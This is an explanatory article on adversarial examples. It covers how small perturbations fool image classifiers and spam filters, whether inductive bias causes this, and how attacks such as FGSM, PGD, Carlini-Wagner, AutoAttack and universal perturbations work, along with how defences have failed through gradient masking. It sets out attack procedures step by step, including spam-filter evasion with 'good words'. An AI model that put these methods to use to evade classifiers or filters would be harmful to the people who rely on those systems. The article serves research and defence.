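# Adversarial examples: how small input changes fool neural networks, and whether the learner's bias is to blame

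## What an adversarial example is, and what a learner's bias is

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed on purpose, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The best-known examples are photographs. A neural network correctly labels a picture of a dog, but after an attacker changes the brightness of the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, the network labels it an airplane, often with high confidence. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported such errors in deep neural networks in December 2013. By 2004, researchers had already pointed out that spammers could get past some spam filters, which used simpler classifiers, by adding harmless words to their messages.

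More than a decade of work has reduced these errors but not eliminated them, and researchers still disagree about the cause. Many different rules can fit the same training pictures. Some researchers blame whatever leads a network to learn a fragile rule when a more robust one would have fit just as well. Others blame the pictures themselves, the geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions, or the way researchers set up the test.

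### How a classifier learns

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard research set, contains 60,000 colour pictures in ten classes. Each picture is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually rescale these numbers to run from 0 to 1. A classifier is a function that takes such a list and returns a probability for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest probability. In a neural network, the function consists of many layers of simple arithmetic, with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called parameters.

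Training sets the network's parameters by reducing the loss, a formula that gives a penalty for each answer. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The computer calculates the gradient, which lists the rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. It then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss and repeats the process with the next batch of pictures, usually many thousands of times. This procedure is called gradient descent. Attackers can use the same calculus to make the answer worse, by holding the parameters fixed, computing how the loss changes with each number in the picture, and changing the picture to increase the loss.

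After training, engineers freeze the parameters and count the correct answers on test pictures they held back. That count is a good forecast of later performance only if all training and test examples come independently from the same source, an assumption that Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, puts at the centre of the problem.

An attacker can break either part of the assumption that test pictures are drawn independently and from the same source as the training pictures. Altered pictures no longer come from that source, and most research on adversarial examples is about this case. Submitting the same picture repeatedly breaks independence. If a classifier is wrong on 2% of ordinary pictures, an attacker who submits them unaltered needs about 50 tries to find a mistake, and can then keep submitting that one picture. Over 10,000 submissions, this raises the error rate from 2% to about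 99.5%.

### Perturbations, budgets and two kinds of accuracy

An attacker takes a picture x, whose correct class is c*, and adds a perturbation δ, which is a list of changes to the picture. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give the usual formal definition. The attack succeeds if the network's most probable class for x + δ is not c* and the size of δ is at most ε, the attacker's budget.

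Two measures of a perturbation's size are in common use. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm is the perturbation's straight-line length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. One perturbation can be larger than another by one measure and smaller by the other. Changing one value of a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.5 gives a norm of 0.5 by both measures. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 (about 0.031), the usual L∞ limit on CIFAR-10, gives a much smaller L∞ norm of 0.031 but a much larger L2 norm of about 1.7.

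*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) justifies a small budget by how images are stored rather than by human vision. Digital pictures often store each value in 256 steps, so changes smaller than 1/255 are lost when the camera saves the file, and a classifier should not react to them. The usual budget is eight such steps, or 8/255, which survives in the file but is still hard for a person to see. The norm is only a rough stand-in for what people notice. A picture shifted sideways by a pixel looks the same to anyone, yet some of its values may change by far more than 8/255.

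A budget is one part of a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, may change and wants. In most of this research, the attacker may change only the test input, must stay within the budget, and wants either any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer. Tampering with the training data is called poisoning and is a separate subject. The attacker's knowledge varies more, from white-box attacks, where the attacker has full access to the model, including its parameters, to black-box attacks, where the attacker can do little more than submit inputs and read the answers.

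The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains an official vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the March 2025 edition by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), defines an adversarial example as a "modified testing sample that induces misclassification or misbehavior" in a model at deployment. This is broader than the working definition in image research, because it sets no limit on the size of the change and "misbehavior" can include errors by systems that do not classify anything. On 9 November 2026, NIST published a new draft that builds on this series, SP 2400-102, for comment until 18 December. The draft has the same title and is by Hamin and four co-authors (2026). According to NIST's bulletin announcing it (2026), it concentrates on attacks on agentic systems, meaning AI that takes actions as well as giving answers.

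Two figures summarise how a classifier does. Suppose it gets 950 of 1,000 test pictures right, and an attack then finds a perturbation within the budget that flips 400 of those 950 to a wrong answer. Clean accuracy, the share of unchanged pictures that it classifies correctly, is 95%. Robust accuracy, the share that it still classifies correctly under attack, is 55%, because 550 pictures survive. The 50 pictures that were wrong from the start count as failures in both figures, since the attacker can simply leave them alone. (The attack's success rate on correctly classified pictures, which is 400 out of 950 or 42%, is a different quantity again.)

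A picture should count towards robust accuracy only if no perturbation within the budget changes the answer. Researchers can't check every perturbation by brute force for a large network, so they run the strongest attacks they have and count the pictures the classifier still gets right. If a better attack next year changes the answer on another 100 pictures, measured robust accuracy drops to 45% even though the classifier is the same. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound, as Salvatore and colleagues point out. It also reflects the worst perturbation the attack could find for each picture, but not the worst choice of pictures, which are an ordinary random sample. Goodfellow objects that a real attacker may get to choose the starting picture too.

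### Inductive bias

Ten points are drawn on a large sheet of paper. Five are crosses, at least 10 cm to the left of the middle, and five are circles, at least 10 cm to the right. The crosses also lie 1 mm below a faint horizontal line, and the circles 1 mm above it. A learner has to find a rule that separates crosses from circles. "Left or right of the middle" and "below or above the line" both get all ten right. New points from the same source follow the same pattern, so an ordinary test cannot distinguish the two rules either.

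The two rules differ in how far the points lie from the decision boundary, where the answer switches. This distance, called the margin, is at least 10 cm for the left-right rule but only 1 mm for the height rule. If an attacker can push each point by up to 2 mm, the left-right rule still gets all ten right, but the height rule can get all ten wrong.

The ten points give no reason to prefer either rule. Whatever makes a learner pick one of them is its inductive bias, and it can come from several places:

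- The architecture, meaning the form of the function. A model that receives only the height of each point cannot express the left-right rule at all.
- The training algorithm. Gradient descent ends at one of many settings of the parameters that fit the data, and which one depends on where it starts and how it moves. Since nobody wrote this preference into the training objective, researchers call it implicit bias. For some simple networks there are proofs of where it leads.
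- The loss. If the penalty drops to zero as soon as a point is on the correct side, training has no reason to move the boundary farther away. If the penalty keeps falling as the point gets deeper into its own side, it does.
- The labels. Mislabel one circle as a cross, and any rule that fits all ten points has to squeeze a boundary between that point and the circles around it.
- Data augmentation, the practice of adding altered copies of the training examples. Add copies of every point moved 2 mm up and 2 mm down, with the same labels, and the height rule no longer fits.

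The last two items, labels and extra copies, could equally be counted as part of the data, because they change what there is to fit as well as the choice among the rules that fit it. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) uses a narrower notion of bias and places it in the hypothesis class (the set of rules that the learner can express) or in the learning algorithm. Some disputes about whether the data or the learner is at fault depend partly on how such items are classified.

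Inductive bias is unrelated to social bias, the unfair treatment of groups of people, although a learner can have both. It is also different from the bias of a statistical estimator, which is the gap between the true value of a quantity and the average of the estimates over many repeated samples. A learner needs an inductive bias, a preference among rules, to generalise, because the ten points alone leave the answer for an eleventh completely open. The complaint against neural networks is that their inductive bias is the wrong one.

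### The claim that the bias is to blame

The weak version of the claim is that the inductive bias of neural networks is one cause of adversarial examples. The strong version is that defences will keep failing unless they correct this bias.

Goodfellow and colleagues took a position close to the weak form in 2014, when they treated adversarial examples as a sign of "fundamental blind spots in our training algorithms". Their argument starts from a linear classifier, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the products. Changing every input by ε in the direction that raises its product raises the total by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of the weights. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 inputs and the usual budget for ε is about 0.031, so the total rises by about 96m. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, and if the weights are all about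 equally large, they typically move the total by less than 2m. Many invisible changes can therefore add up to one large change in the output if they are chosen to move it in the same direction.

Deep networks are not linear, but engineers build them from nearly linear parts because gradient descent works well with such parts. Goodfellow and colleagues summarized the consequence as "Models that are easy to optimize are easy to perturb." They also noted that a large enough network can represent a function that resists small perturbations, but ordinary training does not require such a function and may not find one. Likewise, in the example of the ten points, the learner may end up with the other rule even though the sturdy one is available.

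I would not lean on linearity alone.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) objects to the linear explanation because some adversarial examples do not fit it and less linear classifiers have not turned out more robust. Later versions of the weak claim are less specific about the mechanism. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* cites several experiments as evidence that networks have "an inductive bias that is different from what is required for robustness", and conjectures that this bias does harm when a network perfectly fits mislabelled examples.

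The strong form is harder to find in print. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, came near it when he said in a 2019 *Nature* feature, *Why deep-learning AIs are so easy to fool*, that "There are no fixes for the fundamental brittleness of deep neural networks". He proposed adding other abilities to the networks, such as writing their own code and retaining memories.

The closest recent statement comes from Salvatore and colleagues, though they write of misalignment between machine and human perception rather than inductive bias. They asked how large a region of the space of all possible pictures a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. They repeatedly started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network's confidence passed 90%, then estimated in how many independent directions the resulting pictures varied. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the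 estimate was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For real photographs of a single class, it was about 10. A region that extends in nearly every direction passes close to almost any picture, so an attacker needs only a small change to reach it. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had regions of lower dimension, though even the best were at about 250. Salvatore and colleagues infer that "adversarial robustness cannot be attained without dimensional alignment" between machines and people.

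The trend across the 18 networks is suggestive but only a correlation. None of the networks was trained to shrink the regions, so we can't tell whether smaller regions produce robustness or robust training produces smaller regions as a by-product. The 90% threshold may also affect the trend, because robust networks typically have only 60–70% confidence on the test pictures they get right, so for them the threshold selects unusually extreme inputs.

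More generally, no result could count against the strong form if every defence that fails is said to have left the bias alone and every defence that works is said to have corrected it. Testing it requires a measure of the bias other than robust accuracy, and the dimension of these regions is one candidate. The weak form is easier to test. If it is true, changing the learner while keeping the data fixed should change robust accuracy.

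### Three rival explanations

Adversarial examples may be due to the pictures themselves. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* argues that data contain non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label in new pictures as well as old ones but that a small perturbation can reverse. If two of the crosses on the sheet of paper had been to the right of the middle, while height still sorted all ten points correctly, the height rule would fit better. Any learner that minimises errors would then choose it, without needing a preference among equally good rules.

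If this explanation is right, a classifier trained on the fragile patterns alone should still do well on ordinary pictures, and learners with quite different biases should share adversarial examples if they learn from the same data. Removing the fragile patterns from the data should also help, even if the learner stays the same. The training objective is enough to explain why a classifier uses fragile patterns if they add accuracy that sturdier ones cannot supply. Otherwise, something in the learner must lead it to use them, as the bias claim holds.

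Another rival explanation is geometric. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) connects adversarial examples to the more ordinary mistakes that classifiers make on pictures with random noise. A small calculation shows how the two could be related. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each of a picture's 3,072 values typically moves it an L2 distance of about 5.5 from the original. If the classifier gets 1% of such noisy versions wrong and its decision boundary is flat, the boundary is only about 0.23 from the original, some 24 times closer than a typical noisy version. In two dimensions instead of 3,072, the same 1% error rate would put the boundary farther away than a typical noisy point.

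On this view, robust accuracy should rise as errors on noisy images fall, so Ford and colleagues recommend also testing defences on ordinary image corruptions. A stronger version holds that any classifier with a realistic error rate must have nearby errors, whatever the learner. It rests on proofs whose assumptions need checking, and if it were true without qualification, it should also apply to human vision. The calculation above does not establish this stronger version. It shows that a 1% error rate implies a nearby error, but it takes the 1% as given, and the learner's bias could be the cause of that error rate.

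Finally, the test may be badly posed. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argues that most papers on defences have studied "abstract, toy games" with no link to a specific security concern, and that it is unclear why these errors are a different kind of security problem from any other errors. This argument questions whether adversarial examples are a distinct phenomenon that needs its own explanation. It doesn't propose a cause, so any of the other theories could also be true. If the argument is right, robust accuracy in the laboratory will be a poor guide to how deployed systems fare, and real attackers will seldom bother with invisible perturbations.

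Two examples from Goodfellow show that an attack's average success rate is more informative in some settings than in others. Someone who wears specially patterned glasses to get past face recognition at a guarded door risks arrest with every failed attempt. The share of people for whom such glasses would work is therefore a useful number, at least as long as the attacker cannot buy a copy of the system and practise at home. A forger trying to get past a detector of faked images, however, can upload one candidate after another from anonymous accounts and needs only one to get through, so even a detector with 99% accuracy on a random sample could do poorly in practice.

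## Attack experiments on networks open to inspection

Most of the early experiments were white-box attacks, and their methods remain the basis of most tests of robust accuracy.

### The first searches

One early attack targeted detectors of malicious PDF files. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (presented in 2013, posted online in 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues trained classifiers on counts of about 100 keywords in each file. Keywords are easy to add to a PDF but hard to remove without corrupting the file, so the attack could only raise the counts. It followed the gradient of the classifier's score to make a malicious file look legitimate. Adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear classifier.

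Small neural networks looked much safer only because their scores were almost flat far from the decision boundary. The gradient there was close to zero, so the attack stopped after a few steps. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled each file towards known legitimate ones, the attack had a direction to follow and many more files evaded detection.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, turned to deep networks and photographs. They wanted the smallest perturbation r that would make a network give picture x a label l of their choice. Nobody can solve that problem exactly for a deep network, so they minimised

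c·|r| + loss(x + r, l)

where the first term penalises large changes and the second penalises any answer other than l. They then adjusted the constant c to find a small perturbation that still produced the label.

The search succeeded on every picture tested, in every network. It found changes that made AlexNet, a network trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, label a random selection of photographs "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 256 brightness steps.

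Random noise reduced accuracy far less than adversarial perturbations did. On MNIST, a standard set of small handwritten digits, adversarial perturbations with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel brought a network's accuracy down to 0%. Random noise about 16 times larger made the digits hard for people to read, but a classifier still got 51% of them right.

Adversarial examples also fooled linear classifiers, so a model need not be deep to be vulnerable. The distortion needed ranged from 0.062 to 0.14, depending on how heavily training penalised large weights. Changing the learner in this way did move the boundary away from the data, but the most resistant classifier, trained with the heaviest penalty, got 20% of ordinary test digits wrong, against 7.4% for the one trained with the lightest.

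Szegedy and colleagues spoke of "blind spots" and suggested that adversarial examples might be scattered among ordinary pictures as the rational numbers are among the reals. Every picture would then have one close by, but a random test would almost never find one. They offered this only as a possibility and did not explain why training would produce such a function.

### The fast gradient sign method

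The linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues leads to a much cheaper attack. If w is the list of a linear classifier's weights, a perturbation δ changes its score by

w·δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ

Under an L∞ budget of ε, the attacker can set each δᵢ separately to any value between −ε and ε. The product wᵢδᵢ reaches its maximum, ε|wᵢ|, when δᵢ has magnitude ε and the same sign as wᵢ. The attacker can therefore compute the best perturbation, δ = ε·sign(w), without a search.

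On a CIFAR-10 picture, with ε = 8/255 and weights that are all 0.01 in size, this perturbation shifts the score by about 0.96. Changes of the same size with random signs typically shift it by only √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.017, some 55 times less. If the picture's score is 0.5 from the boundary, the chosen perturbation is easily enough to cross it, but random changes would have to shift the score by nearly 30 times the typical amount.

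A deep network has no single list of weights, but over a short distance its loss L changes almost in a straight line:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ·∇L(x)

The gradient ∇L(x), which lists how fast the loss changes with each input, now does the job of w. To raise the loss as much as possible, the attacker chooses

δ = ε·sign(∇L(x))

This is the fast gradient sign method, and it needs only one gradient computation.

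In the best-known demonstration, Goodfellow and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda to fool GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. They changed each pixel value by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step in an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet's rescaling. The classifier's answer changed from "panda" to "gibbon", as the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) recounts.

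They also measured error rates over whole test sets, allowing larger changes to the inputs. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a linear classifier got 99.9% of the attacked digits wrong. A network built from piecewise linear units got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. A change of 0.25 is plainly visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

Two further results favoured the linear account over the idea that adversarial examples lie in scattered pockets. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved a digit along the attack direction, the network's class scores followed nearly straight segments, and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range of ε. They also trained a network on digits with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel. Its error rate under attack was 86.2%, hardly better than the 89.4% without this training, as one would expect if the effects of random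 changes mostly cancel.

### What the linear account leaves out

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that the score also grows with the number of inputs. A shift of 0.96 is large if the picture's score is 0.5 from the boundary and small if it is 15 away. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 pixels to 200 × 200, about 50 times as many inputs, and trained a linear classifier at each size to tell 3s from 7s. To make the classifier misclassify 99% of the test digits, they needed a change of about 0.16 per pixel at both sizes, so the extra inputs had not made the attack easier.

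They also constructed a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Every picture is 100 × 100 pixels with random noise in the left half. The right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier gives no weight to the left half and about equal weight to each pixel on the right. If those 5,000 weights are 0.01 each, a black half adds 0 to the score, a white half adds 50, and the boundary is at 25. A perturbation of 8/255 shifts the score by about 1.6. An attacker has to turn the whole right half grey to reach the boundary, and a person would then be unsure of the class too.

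Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is a tilted boundary. A classifier can put a large weight on a direction in which the pictures barely vary. This hardly affects its accuracy, but it tilts the boundary so that it runs close to the data. The height rule for the ten points on the sheet of paper is an extreme case. In Tanay and Griffin's experiments, the strength of the penalty on large weights controlled the tilt, and a weak penalty produced the strongest adversarial examples. Since the data stayed the same, this is decent evidence for blaming the learner, but the classifiers were linear, and deep networks may not go wrong in the same way.

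The linear account still explains why a chosen perturbation does so much more than random noise and why a single gradient step is often enough, but not why the boundary is so close. The linear approximation also becomes less accurate with distance. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found that successful perturbations were less aligned with the original gradient as the allowed perturbation size grew.

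### Fooling images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) started with random images instead of real ones, mutated them, and kept any mutant that a network assigned to a class with more confidence than before. Within 200 generations, this typically produced images that a network trained on MNIST classified as digits with 99.99% confidence, although they looked nothing like digits. These "fooling images" fall outside the usual definition of an adversarial example, because the starting image has no correct label and there is no limit on the change.

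ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, was harder. When each pixel mutated independently, the median confidence was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, though images for 45 classes reached 99%. A second method generated each image from a small mathematical network that tends to produce symmetry and repetition. Its median confidence reached 88.11% in 5,000 generations, about as high as for real photographs.

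Many of these images contained a fragment of the right object, such as red stitching on white for a baseball. They often repeated the fragment many times, and removing some of the copies tended to lower the network's confidence slightly. The networks seem to respond to local parts more than to how the parts fit together.

Nguyen and colleagues then retrained the networks with an extra class for fooling images. On MNIST, evolution still produced new images that received 99.99% confidence after 15 rounds of retraining. On ImageNet, one round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. They suspected that the evolved patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from digits.

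Goodfellow and colleagues replied that evolutionary search was unnecessary. They fed random noise to a CIFAR-10 network, which assigned more than 50% probability to some class in 93.4% of cases. To make the network predict a particular class, they added one gradient step to the noise. This worked about 75% of the time on average and 24.7% for "airplane", the hardest class.

Fooling images are fairly direct evidence about inductive bias. The training data contain no static or endless rows of stitching, so a network's answer to such images comes from the way it extends its rule beyond the data. Other learners can respond differently. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose confidence falls with distance from a stored centre, and it made no confident mistakes on random noise. Under the fast gradient sign method it still got 55.4% of MNIST digits wrong,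 though with an average confidence of only 1.2%. It was a poor classifier in other respects, and when they tried deeper models of a similar kind, every one that resisted attack fitted its training data badly.

### Projected gradient descent

One large step relies on the gradient at the starting point being a good guide all the way to the edge of the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and computes a new gradient after each one. Mądry and colleagues made it the standard attack. Its update is

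xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α·sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

where xₜ is the picture after t steps, y is its correct label, α is the step size, and Π stands for projection, which moves any value that has left the allowed range back to the nearest allowed one. A common setting on CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255, α = 2/255 and ten steps:

1. Add a random perturbation within the budget to the original picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every value in the picture.
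3. Move each value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that is now more than 8/255 from the original, or outside the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been ten rounds, then check the network's answer.

If a pixel value is originally 100 on the scale from 0 to 255, the attack may move it between 92 and 108. Suppose the random start puts it at 103. If the gradient is positive for three steps in a row, the value rises to 105, 107 and then 109, and the projection pulls it back to 108. If the gradient then changes sign because other pixels have changed, the value drops to 106. Ten steps of 2 can cover 20, more than the 16 between the two limits, so a value that starts at one limit can still reach the other.

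Mądry and colleagues found that attacks with more steps were more effective against a CIFAR-10 network they had trained to resist attacks. The network's accuracy was 87.3% on clean images. It fell to 56.1% under the single-step fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps.

They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures. The runs ended in many different places, but the final losses for a given picture were close together, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss will do much better than PGD. They acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss could still exist without a gradient search finding them.

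### What later attacks added

PGD asks whether an error exists within a fixed budget. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead looked for the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen wrong class t, as Szegedy and colleagues had, but with a better objective. For the L2 norm, as *Unifying Bilateral Filtering and Adversarial Training for Robust Neural Networks* (2018) sets it out, the attack minimises

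‖δ‖² + c·f(x + δ), with f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

The Z values are the logits, the class scores that the network converts into probabilities. The function f falls as the logit for class t rises relative to the largest other logit, and it stops falling once t's logit is larger by κ. A larger κ therefore makes the network more confident in its mistake. Logits help because when the network is very confident, changing the picture hardly changes the probabilities but still changes the logits. To keep pixel values valid, the attack writes each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and searches over w.

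Carlini and Wagner also built versions of their attack for the L∞ norm and for the number of changed pixels. Their attacks succeeded on 100% of images, even against networks with a defence that had stopped earlier attacks. On ImageNet, they could make one network misclassify pictures by changing only the last bit of each pixel value.

All of these attacks compute a new perturbation for each picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found single perturbations that change the label a network gives to most pictures. Their algorithm goes through a set of training images one at a time. If the current perturbation does not change an image's label, the algorithm adds the smallest further change that does, then shrinks the total if it exceeds a size limit. With an L∞ limit of 10/255 and 10,000 training images, the final perturbation changed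 the label of 78% to 94% of 50,000 new pictures, depending on which of six networks they attacked.

On one network with an L2 budget, the universal perturbation changed 85% of labels, while a random one of the same length changed 10%. To find out why, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the shortest path from each of many pictures to the decision boundary, and found that the directions of these paths had a lot in common. Even a random mixture of the 100 most important shared directions changed the labels of nearly 38% of new pictures. So different pictures share the weakness, which is further evidence against scattered pockets. But either the learner's bias or regularities in the data could make the directions similar.

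PGD has weaknesses of its own. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many of its failures to the fixed step size and to the usual loss. Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks with fixed settings, so that a researcher cannot weaken the test by tuning it badly:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the usual loss with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and halves them when progress stalls, restarting from the best point so far.
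- APGD-DLR uses the same steps with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. The targeted version in AutoAttack aims at up to nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary, and does not try to maximise a loss within the budget.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, for up to 5,000 queries per picture.

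The new loss does not change when all of a network's scores are scaled by the same amount. Suppose the three highest scores are 5, 3 and 1, with the correct class first. Multiplying every score by 100 does not change the network's answer, but it brings the probability of the correct class so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1 and the gradient of the usual loss to zero. In its basic form, the ratio loss is the gap between the first and second scores divided by the gap between the first and third, with a minus sign in front. It equals −0.5 before and after the multiplication, so the attack can continue.

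### When a search fails

A successful attack is easy to verify. Anyone with the network can feed it the altered picture, measure the change and check its answer, without knowing how the attacker found the picture. A failed attack may mean that no change within the allowed size fools the network, or only that the search was too weak to find one.

In one of Croce and Hein's tests, almost every entry in a CIFAR-10 network's gradient was zero, and PGD was ineffective. They divided the network's scores by a constant, which cannot change its answers, and PGD then found many more errors. Across 43 defended networks, the most effective of the usual versions of PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%. Using the automatic step size and the ratio loss together lowered this to 48.53% on the same networks.

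Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test, not the ultimate attack, and later work supports this. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of testing methods, cites an attack called Margin Decomposition that outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

This makes it harder to test the bias claim by changing the learner. A new architecture or training method may move the decision boundary away from the data, or it may only flatten the gradients that the attack follows, as happened with Biggio and colleagues' small networks. Measured robust accuracy rises in both cases. An attack that uses no gradients, such as Square Attack, can sometimes reveal that the gradients were only flattened. If that attack also fails, the errors may still be there, and ruling them out requires a proof.

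## The record of defences proposed and broken

Researchers have published hundreds of defences against adversarial examples. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) lists more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. These may all have left the same problem uncorrected, and the learner's inductive bias is an obvious candidate. How strongly the record supports this explanation depends on how the defences failed.

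### Spam filters

Email filtering went through this cycle before deep networks did. A naive Bayes filter gives every word a weight, adds up the weights in a message, and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. Such filters worked well at first. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) recounts how spammers then learned to add words typical of ordinary mail and to break up telltale words with punctuation. Designers changed the filters to catch these tricks, and spammers found new ones.

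Dalvi and colleagues called this a "never-ending game" and tried to automate the designer's side of it. In their model, each change to a message costs the spammer something, and each delivered message earns something. Suppose a message is 3 points over the threshold, one added word would lower its score by 2 and another by 1.5, and each word costs 1. Adding both words gets the message through at a cost of 2, so a spammer who earns 5 from a delivered message will add them, but one who earns 1.5 won't. A filter that makes the same calculation can estimate which innocent-looking messages are disguised spam, and in their experiments it did far better than a standard filter.

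The model mostly covers one move by each side. It assumes that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer knows the filter's weights. Dalvi and colleagues left open whether the general game has an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither side would want to change.

Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic. Their other 2005 paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measures what a spammer can do without such knowledge. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Both filters consist of weights and a threshold, but they set the weights by different criteria.

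Guessing which words to add to spam worked moderately well. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because spammers had already been using them as padding and the filters had learned to associate them with spam. Words that are common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked better. With the best word list for each filter, adding about 112 words got half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes, and adding about 149 got half past the other filter.

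A spammer who can send test messages needs far fewer words. The attack starts with one blocked and one accepted message and swaps words one at a time until it has two messages that differ by a single word, one blocked and the other accepted. It then adds each dictionary word in turn to the blocked message. Any word that gets the message through is a good one. Thirty such words were enough to get half of the blocked spam past either filter.

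The two filters had the same form and used the same data, so comparing them gives evidence about the learner's bias. The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam, but it relied on more extreme weights. Adding its most innocent-looking word gave a typical blocked message 63% of what it needed to get through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. Naive Bayes was somewhat easier to beat by guesswork, though. The training criterion therefore changed how each filter could fail, but neither was clearly safer.

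Lowd and Meek's preliminary results suggested that frequent retraining helps, but it takes a lot of resources. *Ensembles in Adversarial Classification for Spam* (2009) describes a system designed to detect when its performance is declining, so that it retrains only when necessary. An email provider can accept this cycle of decline and retraining. Most research on image classifiers has the stricter aim of building a fixed network that stays accurate under every perturbation within the budget, including those nobody has thought of yet.

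### How a defence can hide its errors

Most attacks follow the gradient of a network's probabilities. Goodfellow and Papernot, in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, describe a trivial defence, which is to return only the network's top answer. A tiny change to the picture then leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient is zero.

A one-dimensional example shows the flaw. Suppose a picture is a single number x between 0 and 1, and a classifier answers "cat" above 0.6 and "airplane" below. A picture of an airplane has x = 0.5, and the attacker may change x by up to 0.2. If the probability of "cat" rises smoothly from 27% at 0.5 to 73% at 0.7, the slope at 0.5 is about 2, so the attacker can tell that x should increase. If the classifier instead returns only its answer, the curve becomes a step, flat on both sides of 0.6, and an attack that follows the slope stays at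 0.5. But the classifier still answers "cat" at 0.7. The attacker can query it at many points, train a smooth copy on the answers, and follow the copy's slope to 0.7, which also fools the original.

This is called gradient masking. Few researchers do it on purpose, but it is often a side effect of defences, and Carlini and colleagues call it the most common reason for incorrect claims of robustness. It has three usual causes.

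Many defences process the picture before the network receives it, and some of these steps have no usable gradient. If a defence rounds x to one decimal place, for instance, the output moves in jumps. An evaluator can apply the real rounding when computing the answer but treat x as unrounded when computing the gradient. In the example, the gradient is then about 2 again, the attack moves to 0.7, and the real defence answers "cat". For a more complicated step, the evaluator computes the gradient using a smooth function that behaves roughly like it. This function can be crude because the final check always uses the real defence.

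**Randomness.** Some defences resize the picture at random or switch off random parts of the network, so the gradient changes from run to run. An attacker can get around this by averaging the gradient over many runs. Suppose the true gradient for one pixel is 2 and the randomness adds noise with a standard deviation of 20. A single run gives the correct sign only 54% of the time, but the average of 400 runs gives it about 98% of the time.

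*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes a defence against attackers who have to estimate gradients from the scores a model returns. The defence misdirects them consistently, because averaging would remove random noise but not a consistent error. It held up better than two rival defences against two adaptive attacks, one of which uses averaging. However, two attacks are a small test, and misdirecting an attacker does not move the decision boundary.

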